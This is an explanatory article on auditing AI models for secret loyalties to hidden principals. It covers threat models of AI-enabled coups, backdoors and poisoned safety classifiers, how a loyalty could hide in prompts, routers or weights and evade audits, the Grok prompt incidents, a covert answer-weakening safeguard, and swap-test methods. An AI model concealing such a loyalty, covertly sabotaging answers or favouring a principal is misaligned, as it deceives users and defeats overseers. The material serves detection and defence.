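# Auditing AI models for hidden loyalties and secret principals

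## What a secret loyalty is

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone has deliberately built into an AI model to make it advance the interests of a particular person, company, faction or state. Auditing for secret loyalties means looking for such a disposition, or at least finding some evidence that a model has none.

Suppose a party worker asks an AI assistant how to handle a reporter who is about to publish damaging documents about a politician. For almost any politician, the assistant suggests checking the documents, preparing an answer and calling a lawyer. For one politician, it nudges the worker toward threatening the reporter. It still fixes code and explains tax forms for everybody, so a user who never asks about that politician has no way to notice the difference. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately built the first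 models of roughly this kind to test whether auditors could catch them.

### The definition

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or other affected parties. The paper calls that actor the principal.

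The word "caused" covers deliberate interference at any stage that shapes a language model's behavior. That behavior comes from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, a shorter stage, the developer adjusts the weights further with selected examples or rewards, so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. Whoever deploys the finished model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before each conversation and that users normally don't see. The model's behavior alone doesn't reveal anyone's purpose, so an auditor who finds that a model favors a politician still has to find out whether someone deliberately made it do so.

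A secret loyalty has a specific principal, so auditors can start by listing the people and institutions with both the motive and the means to plant one. That list is shorter than a list of every hidden goal a model might have, which nobody could complete. Dave Banerjee, a researcher who works on protecting AI systems from tampering, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly company leaders and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training systems is included. These numbers are guesses, though the order of magnitude seems reasonable. Testing each candidate properly still takes a lot of work, because a model may show favoritism only in some situations.

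Under the definition, a loyalty can be undisclosed even if people at the developer know all about it. A chief executive who orders one and hides it from customers and inspectors has created a secret loyalty, as has a spy who secretly inserts one.

### Two dimensions

Secret loyalties differ in how often they come into play and in how much the model decides for itself. Kwon and colleagues call the range of circumstances that bring out the loyalty its activation breadth. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from one fixed response to anything it judges useful to the principal. The corners look something like this:

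| | Fixed action | Action the model selects |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | A code word in a file leads a coding assistant to insert one particular security flaw, which a foreign intelligence service can exploit | A password identifies the principal, and the model then helps that person with anything, including tasks it refuses everyone else |
| Broad activation | Whatever the conversation is about, the model works in a recommendation for the principal's company | The model weighs every task for a chance to help the principal and picks the means to suit |

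Published experiments have mostly studied narrow loyalties. Kwon and colleagues propose a research agenda that includes the open question of whether anyone can build the model in the bottom right corner with current methods. An auditor has few chances to see a narrow loyalty at work and many chances to see a broad one, but a broadly loyal model that selects its own moments and methods may do nothing that looks wrong in isolation.

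### What people confuse it with

A backdoor makes a model respond to a trigger with a hidden behavior, usually a fixed output for a fixed input. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a recent example in which researchers made small changes to a model, without retraining it, so that an AI agent executed an attacker's command whenever a specific trigger appeared. In that case, the attacker chooses both when the model misbehaves and what it does. With a broad loyalty, Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker supplies only a goal. The model has to work out who the principal is, what the principal wants, whether it is safe to act and what would help.

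That makes some older detection tools less reliable. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change to an input that will push a model into a given answer, and flags an unusually small change as a sign of a planted shortcut. A model that acts on its own interpretation of a situation may contain no such shortcut.

Secret loyalties and backdoors can overlap, since a loyalty activated by a password has a trigger like any backdoor. Researchers disagree about how much the term "secret loyalty" should cover. Kwon and colleagues include narrow, fixed reactions as long as they serve an undisclosed principal. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, reserves "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger, and classes simple backdoors and ideological slants as lesser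 forms of subversion. Researchers have already built secret loyalties in the laboratory under the wider definition, but nobody seems to have shown one yet that meets the stricter one.

Loyalty is not in itself a fault in an AI model. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate the price of a car wants it on their side, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) measures lapses in that loyalty as failures. Its test gives an agent a task, some private facts and some private limits, then has it talk with a counterparty. A secret loyalty differs because it is not disclosed. If a developer publishes a rule that its model should favor the company, customers can leave and regulators can object. Those checks may or may not work, but customers and regulators can't use them against a loyalty they don't know about.

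Incidental bias, which is favoritism that nobody intended, is harder to distinguish from a planted loyalty because the two can look identical from outside. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own maker than on the other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers intended the favoritism or it arose unintentionally during training.

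Models can also acquire unintended goals, not just unintended slants. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* separates the origin of a hidden goal from its content. An extremist might deliberately plant an ideology that serves no particular principal. A loyalty could also arise by accident, if a badly designed reward left a model loyal to the chief executive. Something similar may explain why xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions.

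When someone deliberately plants a loyalty in a model, auditors face an adversary, which they don't when a goal emerges from training by itself. That person can learn which audits the developer runs and rework the model until it passes them. They also leave traces in logs, data and altered files, and risk their career and perhaps their freedom.

### Why people want these audits

Much of the demand comes from an argument about coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and their reluctance is one of the main checks on power. If AI systems do these people's jobs, a would-be ruler no longer needs their consent.

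Such a ruler might openly demand systems that obey one person, which the three researchers count as a separate danger. But open demands attract scrutiny. A secret loyalty avoids that scrutiny, because an army could buy a system that passes every test and still obeys someone outside the chain of command. The plotter wouldn't need the whole army either, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

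Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant a secret loyalty. In April 2025, they judged that planting one in a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it takes a lot of technical work. But they worry that once AI systems do most AI research, an executive could give that work to those systems, with few human colleagues left to notice.

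Automated research also allows a loyalty to spread. A model that helps build its successor could tamper with the training data or the training process so that the successor shares its loyalty, and the successor could then do the same. Davidson, in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, imagines a model that aims both to serve one person and to plant the same loyalty in other powerful systems. By the time a defense ministry inspects the product, the decisive tampering may have happened several model generations earlier. Kwon finds this somewhat reassuring because a loyalty can only spread through the systems that developers use to build models, and defenders can monitor those systems. This reassurance depends on the monitoring models not being compromised too.

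Even someone who doubts the coup scenario has reason to want audits, because a slight bias in ordinary advice may be enough to do harm. In the randomized trial *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored. The participants didn't know this, and the agent argued honestly for its side. They chose the option it favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their decisions afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

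The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much weaker effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agents in this trial had no principal, but the result suggests that a model with one could exert much of its influence through its choice of method, well before anyone asks for its conclusion.

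### Reasons for doubt

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone deliberately training a loyalty into a deployed frontier model. The nearest deliberate case is a change to Grok's system prompt. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, that someone had modified the prompt to steer Grok away from sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The change was intentional and favored named people, but it was a plain-text instruction that anyone with access to the prompt could read and delete. Tampering through training data has also reached a deployed model, though the result was a backdoor with no principal behind it. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and gave users a way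 past the model's safety rules.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence in either direction, because a successful secret loyalty would go unreported. A better reason for caution is that a catastrophic one would require a lot. In a separate essay, Banerjee names three conditions that must all hold at once.

The loyalty condition is that the model ends up with the goal the attacker intended. Training can overshoot. In one experiment, models fine-tuned on insecure code went on to endorse violence in conversations unrelated to programming. Someone aiming for a subtle lean toward North Korea might get a model that praises authoritarian governments in general, which could reveal the loyalty. Banerjee thinks attackers can already meet this condition or soon will, because models with planted loyalties have so far behaved as intended. But those models had narrow loyalties or simply favored a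 country, which falls far short of planning on someone's behalf.

The concealment condition requires the model to hide its loyalty from the developer and other legitimate overseers. A human spy has private thoughts and channels, but developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and cut off any channel they don't watch. Banerjee regards this condition as the least certain of the three and doesn't expect it to hold back more capable models forever.

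The capability condition is that the model is capable enough and deployed widely enough to change the course of events. Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities might be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control of robots and other physical systems. Banerjee thinks automated research would come first. The persuasion threshold is speculative. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but expected that this might change soon.

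A model would have to meet these conditions to cause a catastrophe. The assistant that nudges a party worker toward threatening a reporter meets much weaker ones, and most auditing experiments study models closer to that assistant than to a plotter.

### What auditors can see, and how they keep score

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. A loyalty that doesn't show in the outputs an auditor collects might still leave evidence in the weights or activations.

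Since there are no confirmed real cases, researchers test their methods on models they have deliberately given a known hidden behavior. Researchers call these model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Because they know which models have a hidden loyalty, they can count both the loyalties a method misses and its false positives, where it flags a model that has none.

AUROC, a common measure of a detector's performance, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.0. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares detectors with and without white-box access on a related task, catching language models in lies. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 example transcripts but no view of the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation.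 They averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one hidden layer, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. Mistral was the only one of the four models studied for which more data could make up for the missing access.

A test with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because secret loyalties are presumably rare. If one model in a thousand has a secret loyalty, and the test catches 90% of such models but wrongly flags 5% of the others, then testing a thousand models would produce about 50 false alarms and at most one real detection.

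## Where a loyalty can sit in a deployed AI system

The assistant a customer uses is a chain of components, and the model's weights are only one of them. Suppose the party worker types the question about the reporter into a chat app. The app collects whatever it has stored about the worker from earlier conversations and adds the system prompt. A classifier, usually a small model that sorts text into categories such as harmless and dangerous, checks the request. Routing code picks the model that will answer, since many products send some questions to a cheaper or more restricted model. If the question needs fresh facts, the system runs a search and adds the results to the model's input. The main weights then produce a reply, sometimes together with an add-on fine-tune, a small set of extra weights that adapts the model to one customer. Another classifier may check the reply before the worker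 sees it.

Someone who wants the reply to favor one politician could interfere at any of these points. If they rig only the search or the routing, the model itself has no loyalty, but the worker still gets slanted advice. The table below describes common practice, which varies a good deal between companies.

| Place | Who can normally change it | How quickly | Record it leaves | Audit that would see a loyalty there |
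|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | The developer's training staff | Weeks or months by training; minutes by swapping the file | Training logs and saved versions | White-box inspection; black-box tests that happen to meet the activation condition |
| Add-on fine-tune | The developer, or a customer with fine-tuning access | Hours to days | A job log and a separate file | Tests of that customer's version; tests of the main model miss it |
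| System prompt | Product engineers, or the business deploying the model | Minutes | Edit history, if staff can't bypass it | Reading the text, then testing with and without it |
| Search and retrieval | Search engineers, database owners, anyone who publishes a web page | Minutes to days | Good for internal databases, poor for the open web | Inspecting what the search returned; repeating the question with fixed documents |
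| Stored memory | The user, the assistant, the developer's engineers | Seconds | Saved entries, which the user may not be able to read | Comparing the account with a fresh one |
| Routing code | Infrastructure engineers | Minutes | Code history and a log of each request | Reviewing code and logs; sending the same request to a known model |
| Classifiers | Safety staff, and whoever supplies their training data | Minutes for a threshold, days for retraining | Version history and logs of blocked requests | Testing the classifier separately |

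### Testing one part and testing the whole

An audit of the weights gives no information about the prompt or the routing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that June, shows how much these other components can matter. Anthropic offers the same weights as two products: Mythos 5, for a few vetted partners, and Fable 5, which is open to the public. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that pass requests on subjects such as cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. About a fifth of Fable 5's runs triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 finished the task in those runs.

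Anthropic acknowledges that its main alignment tests covered the bare model and missed the effects of the safeguards and of switching between models. It therefore ran a smaller set of about 440 investigations on Fable 5 with the safeguards on. These focused on attempted misuse, and in more than half of the conversations, requests fell back to Opus 4.8. An auditor who had studied only the shared weights would have known little about the answers users got in those cases.

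Testing through the public interface covers the whole system, but an auditor who finds a slant can't tell which component caused it. Someone with inside access has to start with the bare model and add one component at a time, such as the prompt and then search, until the slant appears. Even if every component tests clean on its own, the system could still have a hidden loyalty, because a loyalty in the weights might respond only to a phrase in one customer's prompt.

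### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

The best-documented slants outside the weights come from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. In February 2025, about a week after the release of Grok 3, a user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. The list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation," eWeek reported. VentureBeat credits the discovery to screenshots from a user known as Wyatt Walls. The order was in Grok's search instructions, according to The Decoder (2025), so it affected which sources Grok used without changing the weights.

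Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change on February 23. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his account that an employee made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. It is unclear how long the instruction had been active by then, though Grok 3 had been public for only about a week.

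The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory that white South Africans are victims of a genocide, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). People who asked about a baseball player's performance or a picture of a dog got replies about murdered farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times investigative reporter, with documenting the pattern first, on the same day. On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, which The Decoder suggests may have been a side effect of the same edit.

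xAI gave its explanation that evening. The statement, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes, blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, tighten the review and set up a monitoring team around the clock. The statement named nobody. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had posted about murdered white farmers the day before, but conceded that it had no proof.

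Users caught both changes because the changes were clumsy. Grok printed the February instruction on request, and its replies in May were absurd. A subtler instruction, covering one politician in a prompt that the model would not reveal, could have lasted much longer. A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the May change. An alert on every edit to the prompt might have caught it within minutes, and xAI evidently had some record of the edit, since the company could say when it happened.

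Publishing the prompts did make later changes easier to argue about. In July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Critics could point to the wording of the instruction, which had a political slant but named no beneficiary.

But a published prompt lets outsiders check only one of the places listed in the table. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The site suspected fine-tuning or some adjustment to the output. A routine model update or different search results could also explain the change, and nobody outside the company could tell which it was. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such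 other controls.

### A hidden safeguard in 2026

No comparable tampering with a prompt seems to have come to light in 2026. The closest parallel is a safeguard that Anthropic itself disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9. It applied to requests about frontier language-model development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. The original passage, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), said that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would make answers less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying an add-on fine-tune. A user could therefore get a deliberately weakened answer from a model whose main weights had not changed.

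Anthropic had published this safeguard, though only in a paragraph of a 319-page document, so it was not a secret loyalty. The company said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. Critics thought it was holding back competitors. The safeguard could have served both purposes. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage." Anthropic apologized the day after the release and replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

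People learned about the safeguard by reading about it, and users would have had great trouble finding it by testing. Anthropic expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, and the weakened answers would still have looked like attempts to help. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said it chose an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so making it robust takes time. Anyone hiding a loyalty would have the same reason to keep it invisible.

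### Why prompts are easier to clean than weights

An auditor who has the real system prompt can search it for names, compare it with last week's version, and delete a line to see whether the behavior changes. A loyalty in the weights can't be deleted this way because it isn't stored as a line of text. Banerjee and Aarne contrast a change to software code, which security tools can flag, with poisoned training, whose effects become part of everything the model has learned. The developer can train the model further, but can't be sure that this removes the loyalty rather than suppressing it. They can also return to an earlier version of the model, but must then repeat months of work.

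Developers see the same difference when they fix ordinary faults. Tests before the June release showed that Anthropic's new model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic mostly addressed this by updating its chat app's system prompt, and left the training fix for future models.

Weights are easier to check when someone has replaced the approved file with a tampered one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signatures and checksums (short codes computed from a file that change if the file does) for each saved version, which expose a swap. They don't detect a loyalty that entered during approved training, because the approved file already contains it.

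Reading a prompt isn't always enough to detect a loyalty either. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. They varied two sentences in the system prompt to say that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version told the model to be objective. In half the runs, the chief executive was about to miss a profit target and lose a $250,000 bonus, and cutting the investment could prevent this.

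Models reporting to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe. Models reporting to the auditor cut 4.3 points more. The difference between the two narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus. A follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, produced better evidence. Their response was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's own and 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. These prompts contain no request for favoritism, so someone auditing the system by reading them without running them would probably have found nothing wrong.

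### Compromised classifiers and routers

A compromised classifier matters even if the main model has no hidden loyalty, because classifiers help determine who gets the model's full abilities. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Fable 5 has the same weights, but its classifiers restrict public access to those abilities. If a classifier exempted one principal's requests from its checks, that principal would have something close to the unrestricted model.

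A classifier could also put other people at a disadvantage. For example, it might block criticism of one company slightly more often than criticism of its rivals. Users would probably blame an overcautious filter. Such a small bias would be hard to pick out because filters make many unintentional errors, and Anthropic warned users to expect more of them while it refined the Fable classifiers.

Developers also use classifiers to monitor their own models for misconduct. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. The classifier lost so little of its general robustness that people trying to break it could have missed the change. A monitor with such a backdoor could overlook behavior that would expose a loyalty in the main model. But a classifier does one narrow job, so an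 auditor with direct access can test it far more thoroughly than they could test a general-purpose assistant.

A router can favor someone just by choosing which model answers. If it sends questions about one company to a model that happens to favor that company, each model may pass its own audit, because the auditors don't know which questions reach it. Fable 5's visible switching would help. The chat app tells users which model took over, and developers who use the API get a stated reason when a safeguard blocks a request. But whoever rigs the routing code may be able to alter those notices too, so an auditor also needs request logs that the routing engineers can't edit.

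## Testing for favoritism by changing only the name

An auditor with black-box access can run a swap test by making the same request twice and changing only the name. If the party worker's assistant keeps recommending a lawyer when the request names one politician and threats when it names another, the name must be causing the difference, because nothing else in the request changed.

### From the request to the score

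The auditor first lists candidate principals and chooses several matched controls for each, meaning people or organizations as similar to the candidate as possible. For a governor, the controls might be other governors of the same party who are about as famous and have had about as many scandals.

The auditor next writes scenarios in which the principal has something at stake. For example, a reporter with documents that could damage the governor gives a loyal model a reason to misbehave. A request for a birthday poem about the governor reveals little, because a loyal model and an honest one would both write something nice. A script then inserts each name into otherwise identical text and runs every version many times in fresh conversations, because models usually vary their answers.

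Finally, a person or another AI model scores the answers against fixed criteria, for example 1 for advice to intimidate the reporter and 0 for lawful advice. Before grading, the auditor replaces every name with a neutral label so that the grader doesn't know whom an answer is about. This matters most when the grader is an AI model, which could share the tested model's favoritism and leniently score the answers the auditor is looking for.

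Social scientists have long used this design to measure discrimination in hiring. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and count the replies. In the best-known study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. Names such as Emily and Greg drew about 50% more callbacks than names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The gap across thousands of applications revealed discrimination that no single rejection could have proved. AI auditors can repeat the test more easily, because a model without stored memory starts every conversation afresh, while an employer who receives 50 nearly identical résumés will get suspicious.

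### How many runs it takes

The basic estimate is a subtraction:

gap = mean score for the principal − mean score for the controls

If the suspected model recommends intimidation in 70% of runs about the governor and 60% of runs about the controls, the gap is 10 percentage points. An ordinary model might treat this governor differently too, perhaps because news stories describe the governor's staff as aggressive. The auditor therefore runs the same test on a reference model, which should be as similar as possible but free of the suspected loyalty, and subtracts again:

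excess gap = gap in the suspected model − gap in the reference model

Economists call this a difference in differences. If the reference model's rates are 64% and 60%, its gap is 4 points. Subtracting that from the audited model's 10-point gap leaves an excess gap of 6 points. If the reference model has the same loyalty, the subtraction removes the evidence of it.

Testing only one model can easily lead to the wrong conclusion, so a reference model is worth having for comparison. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger checked 20 outputs from each model by hand. The smallest model in which they planted a loyalty showed the loyal behavior in 40% of them. But the same model without the planted loyalty also produced loyal-looking outputs 70% of the time in response to extreme prompts.

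The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the gap. By the usual conventions, a test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when there is no difference, and should detect a real difference 80% of the time. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each arm (one arm for the principal, one for the controls) is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

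Detecting a difference between rates of 70% and 60% takes about 350 runs per arm, or 700 conversations. Halving the gap to 5 points raises this to nearly 1,500 runs per arm. With 20 runs per arm, the test reliably detects only gaps of about 40 points or more. A difference in differences has four arms, each with its own random error, so detecting an excess gap of 10 points takes about 700 runs per arm, or 2,800 conversations.

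These figures assume that the runs are independent evidence about the model's behavior in general. Running one scenario 350 times gives a precise answer only about that scenario. Small changes in wording can also change the model's output for no obvious reason. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after minor edits to the prompt. Spreading the runs over many wordings and scenarios is safer.

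Their own experiments show how much easier large effects are to study. An AI investigator edits a prompt, collects 30 responses to each version and measures how often a behavior occurs. In their evaluation, they counted an edit as changing the behavior only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such edits, cost about $1 to $2. An auditor who had the right name and scenario could confirm a loyalty that strong cheaply, but confirming the slight lean that a careful attacker would prefer takes far more runs.

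### Tests of political favoritism

Published tests on deployed models mostly look for favoritism toward a party, a country or a developer, and many change more than a name.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics. Each pair covers the same topic from opposing political viewpoints, for example Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An AI grader judges whether the model gave both sides similar depth, effort and evidence. In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for its newer model Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. The improvement was on requests for humorous political stories and for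 persuasion.

The choice of grader made some difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Such responses matter in a loyalty audit because a model can protect its principal by answering the principal's critics politely without helping them.

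OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that asks about each topic with five different slants, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. It covers 100 topics with about 500 questions, and an AI grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. The models answered angry liberal questions less neutrally than angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, partly because people seldom ask about politics, but a loyalty that affected one response in 20,000 (0.005%) would be consistent with that estimate.

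Neither test specifically measures loyalty to a principal. A model could be loyal to one senator and fair about everything else, and its average would barely change.

An October 2026 study by Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used a more direct method and got much more extreme results. The researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface, which it said doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

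Earlier versions of both models had done fairly well on Anthropic's test. The results don't strictly conflict, because the versions differ and the two methods measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same party whenever it has to choose. Some of the lean may come from search. Grok's search results included posts from X in 41% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

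These results also affect the choice of controls. If a model picks Republicans 92% of the time, the controls for a Republican suspected of being its principal have to be other Republicans, because a comparison with a Democrat will show a huge gap whether or not there is a loyalty.

### Countries and developers

Tests for national favoritism have a similar difficulty, because countries have real histories. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models neutral descriptions of disputed historical events along with rival national accounts from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models favored some countries' accounts over others, and simple instructions to be unbiased had little effect. Swapping the country labels sometimes strengthened the bias, but sometimes the models detected that the label didn't fit the account. When that happens,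 a model's answer may reflect the mismatch rather than how it treats the country.

Mazeika and colleagues avoid historical facts by asking models to make trade-offs. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they have a model compare outcomes such as a given number of lives saved in one country or another. From its choices, they estimate how much the model values N units of a good X, using the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

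where a and b are fitted separately for each good. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much value as going from 100 to 200. The "exchange rate" is the number of units of one good that the model values as much as a given amount of another. For example, if two countries have a = 1 and the first country's b is 0.7 higher, the model values one life there about as much as two lives in the second country, because ln(2) is about 0.7.

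Mazeika and colleagues report morally troubling biases in the models they tested. Their method also covers the well-being of specific individuals, so an auditor could add candidate principals and matched controls to those individuals. The results would still describe hypothetical choices that users are unlikely to ask for.

Favoritism toward a model's own developer is easier to test, since the auditor already knows which company and leaders to try. Finke and Casper's comparison of news stories found this favoritism in models from four of seven companies. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, 2025) ran 72 experiments on eight models to find out what it depends on. In most of these, a model received a list of good and bad words and had to write one of two names after each. GPT-4o's answers favored GPT over Gemini 98% of the time in ChatGPT's web interface,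 but 53% of the time through the API, which is close to chance.

The difference depended on whether the model had been told its name. When the researchers added a line telling the model it was ChatGPT, it again preferred GPT, 94% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, it preferred GPT only 0.2% of the time and favored Gemini almost every time. Its preference between companies followed the same pattern. It favored OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, but only 10% of the time when told it was a competitor.

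An audit through the developer interface could therefore have found no favoritism in GPT-4o even though ChatGPT's users were encountering it every day. The reversal also suggests an easy extra check, which is to assign the model different identities and see whether its preference follows them. If it does, the preference looks more like self-preference than loyalty to one fixed company.

### Names carry information

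A well-known weakness of the résumé studies is that a first name can suggest social class as well as race, so an employer may be reacting to either. The names of politicians and companies carry far more information. A model that recommends extra caution about one company might be loyal to a competitor, or it might be reacting to the company's record of fraud.

Even innocent names can change a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when two of its values were called "max" and "min". When they renamed the values "a" and "b" but kept the arithmetic the same, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had suggested a wrong interpretation of the code.

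Fame often confounds these tests. When Lehr and colleagues tested preferences between chief executives, models consistently rated Google's Sundar Pichai highest. Even GPT-4o, told that it was ChatGPT, favored Sam Altman over Pichai only 38% of the time. The researchers think this is partly because Pichai and Altman are better known to the public. An auditor who used only one control might have reported that an OpenAI model was loyal to Pichai.

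Invented controls have no history, but a model may treat someone it has never heard of differently from a public figure. Comparing the suspected principal with many real controls is usually better. If 19 similar governors get scores between 52% and 71%, a score of 70% for the suspected principal is unremarkable. The suspected principal would score higher than all 19 by luck only one time in 20. Even then, there may be an innocent reason why one governor stands out, and a reference model helps rule this out only if it has learned much the same facts.

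### Opinions and actions

Most of these tests measure what a model writes about someone, which may be a poor guide to what it would do for them. Lehr and colleagues mention earlier research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but didn't systematically favor men when choosing people for those jobs.

To test whether self-preference affects decisions, researchers asked models to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. One candidate for a marketing job praised GPT and dismissed Gemini, while another did the reverse. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave the pro-GPT candidate an average score of 5.17 on a seven-point scale and the pro-Gemini candidate 4.98. Across all the decisions, models significantly favored the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, and telling them to be neutral barely helped. However, the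 ratings often differed by less than a quarter of a point, a far less striking effect than the word lists suggest.

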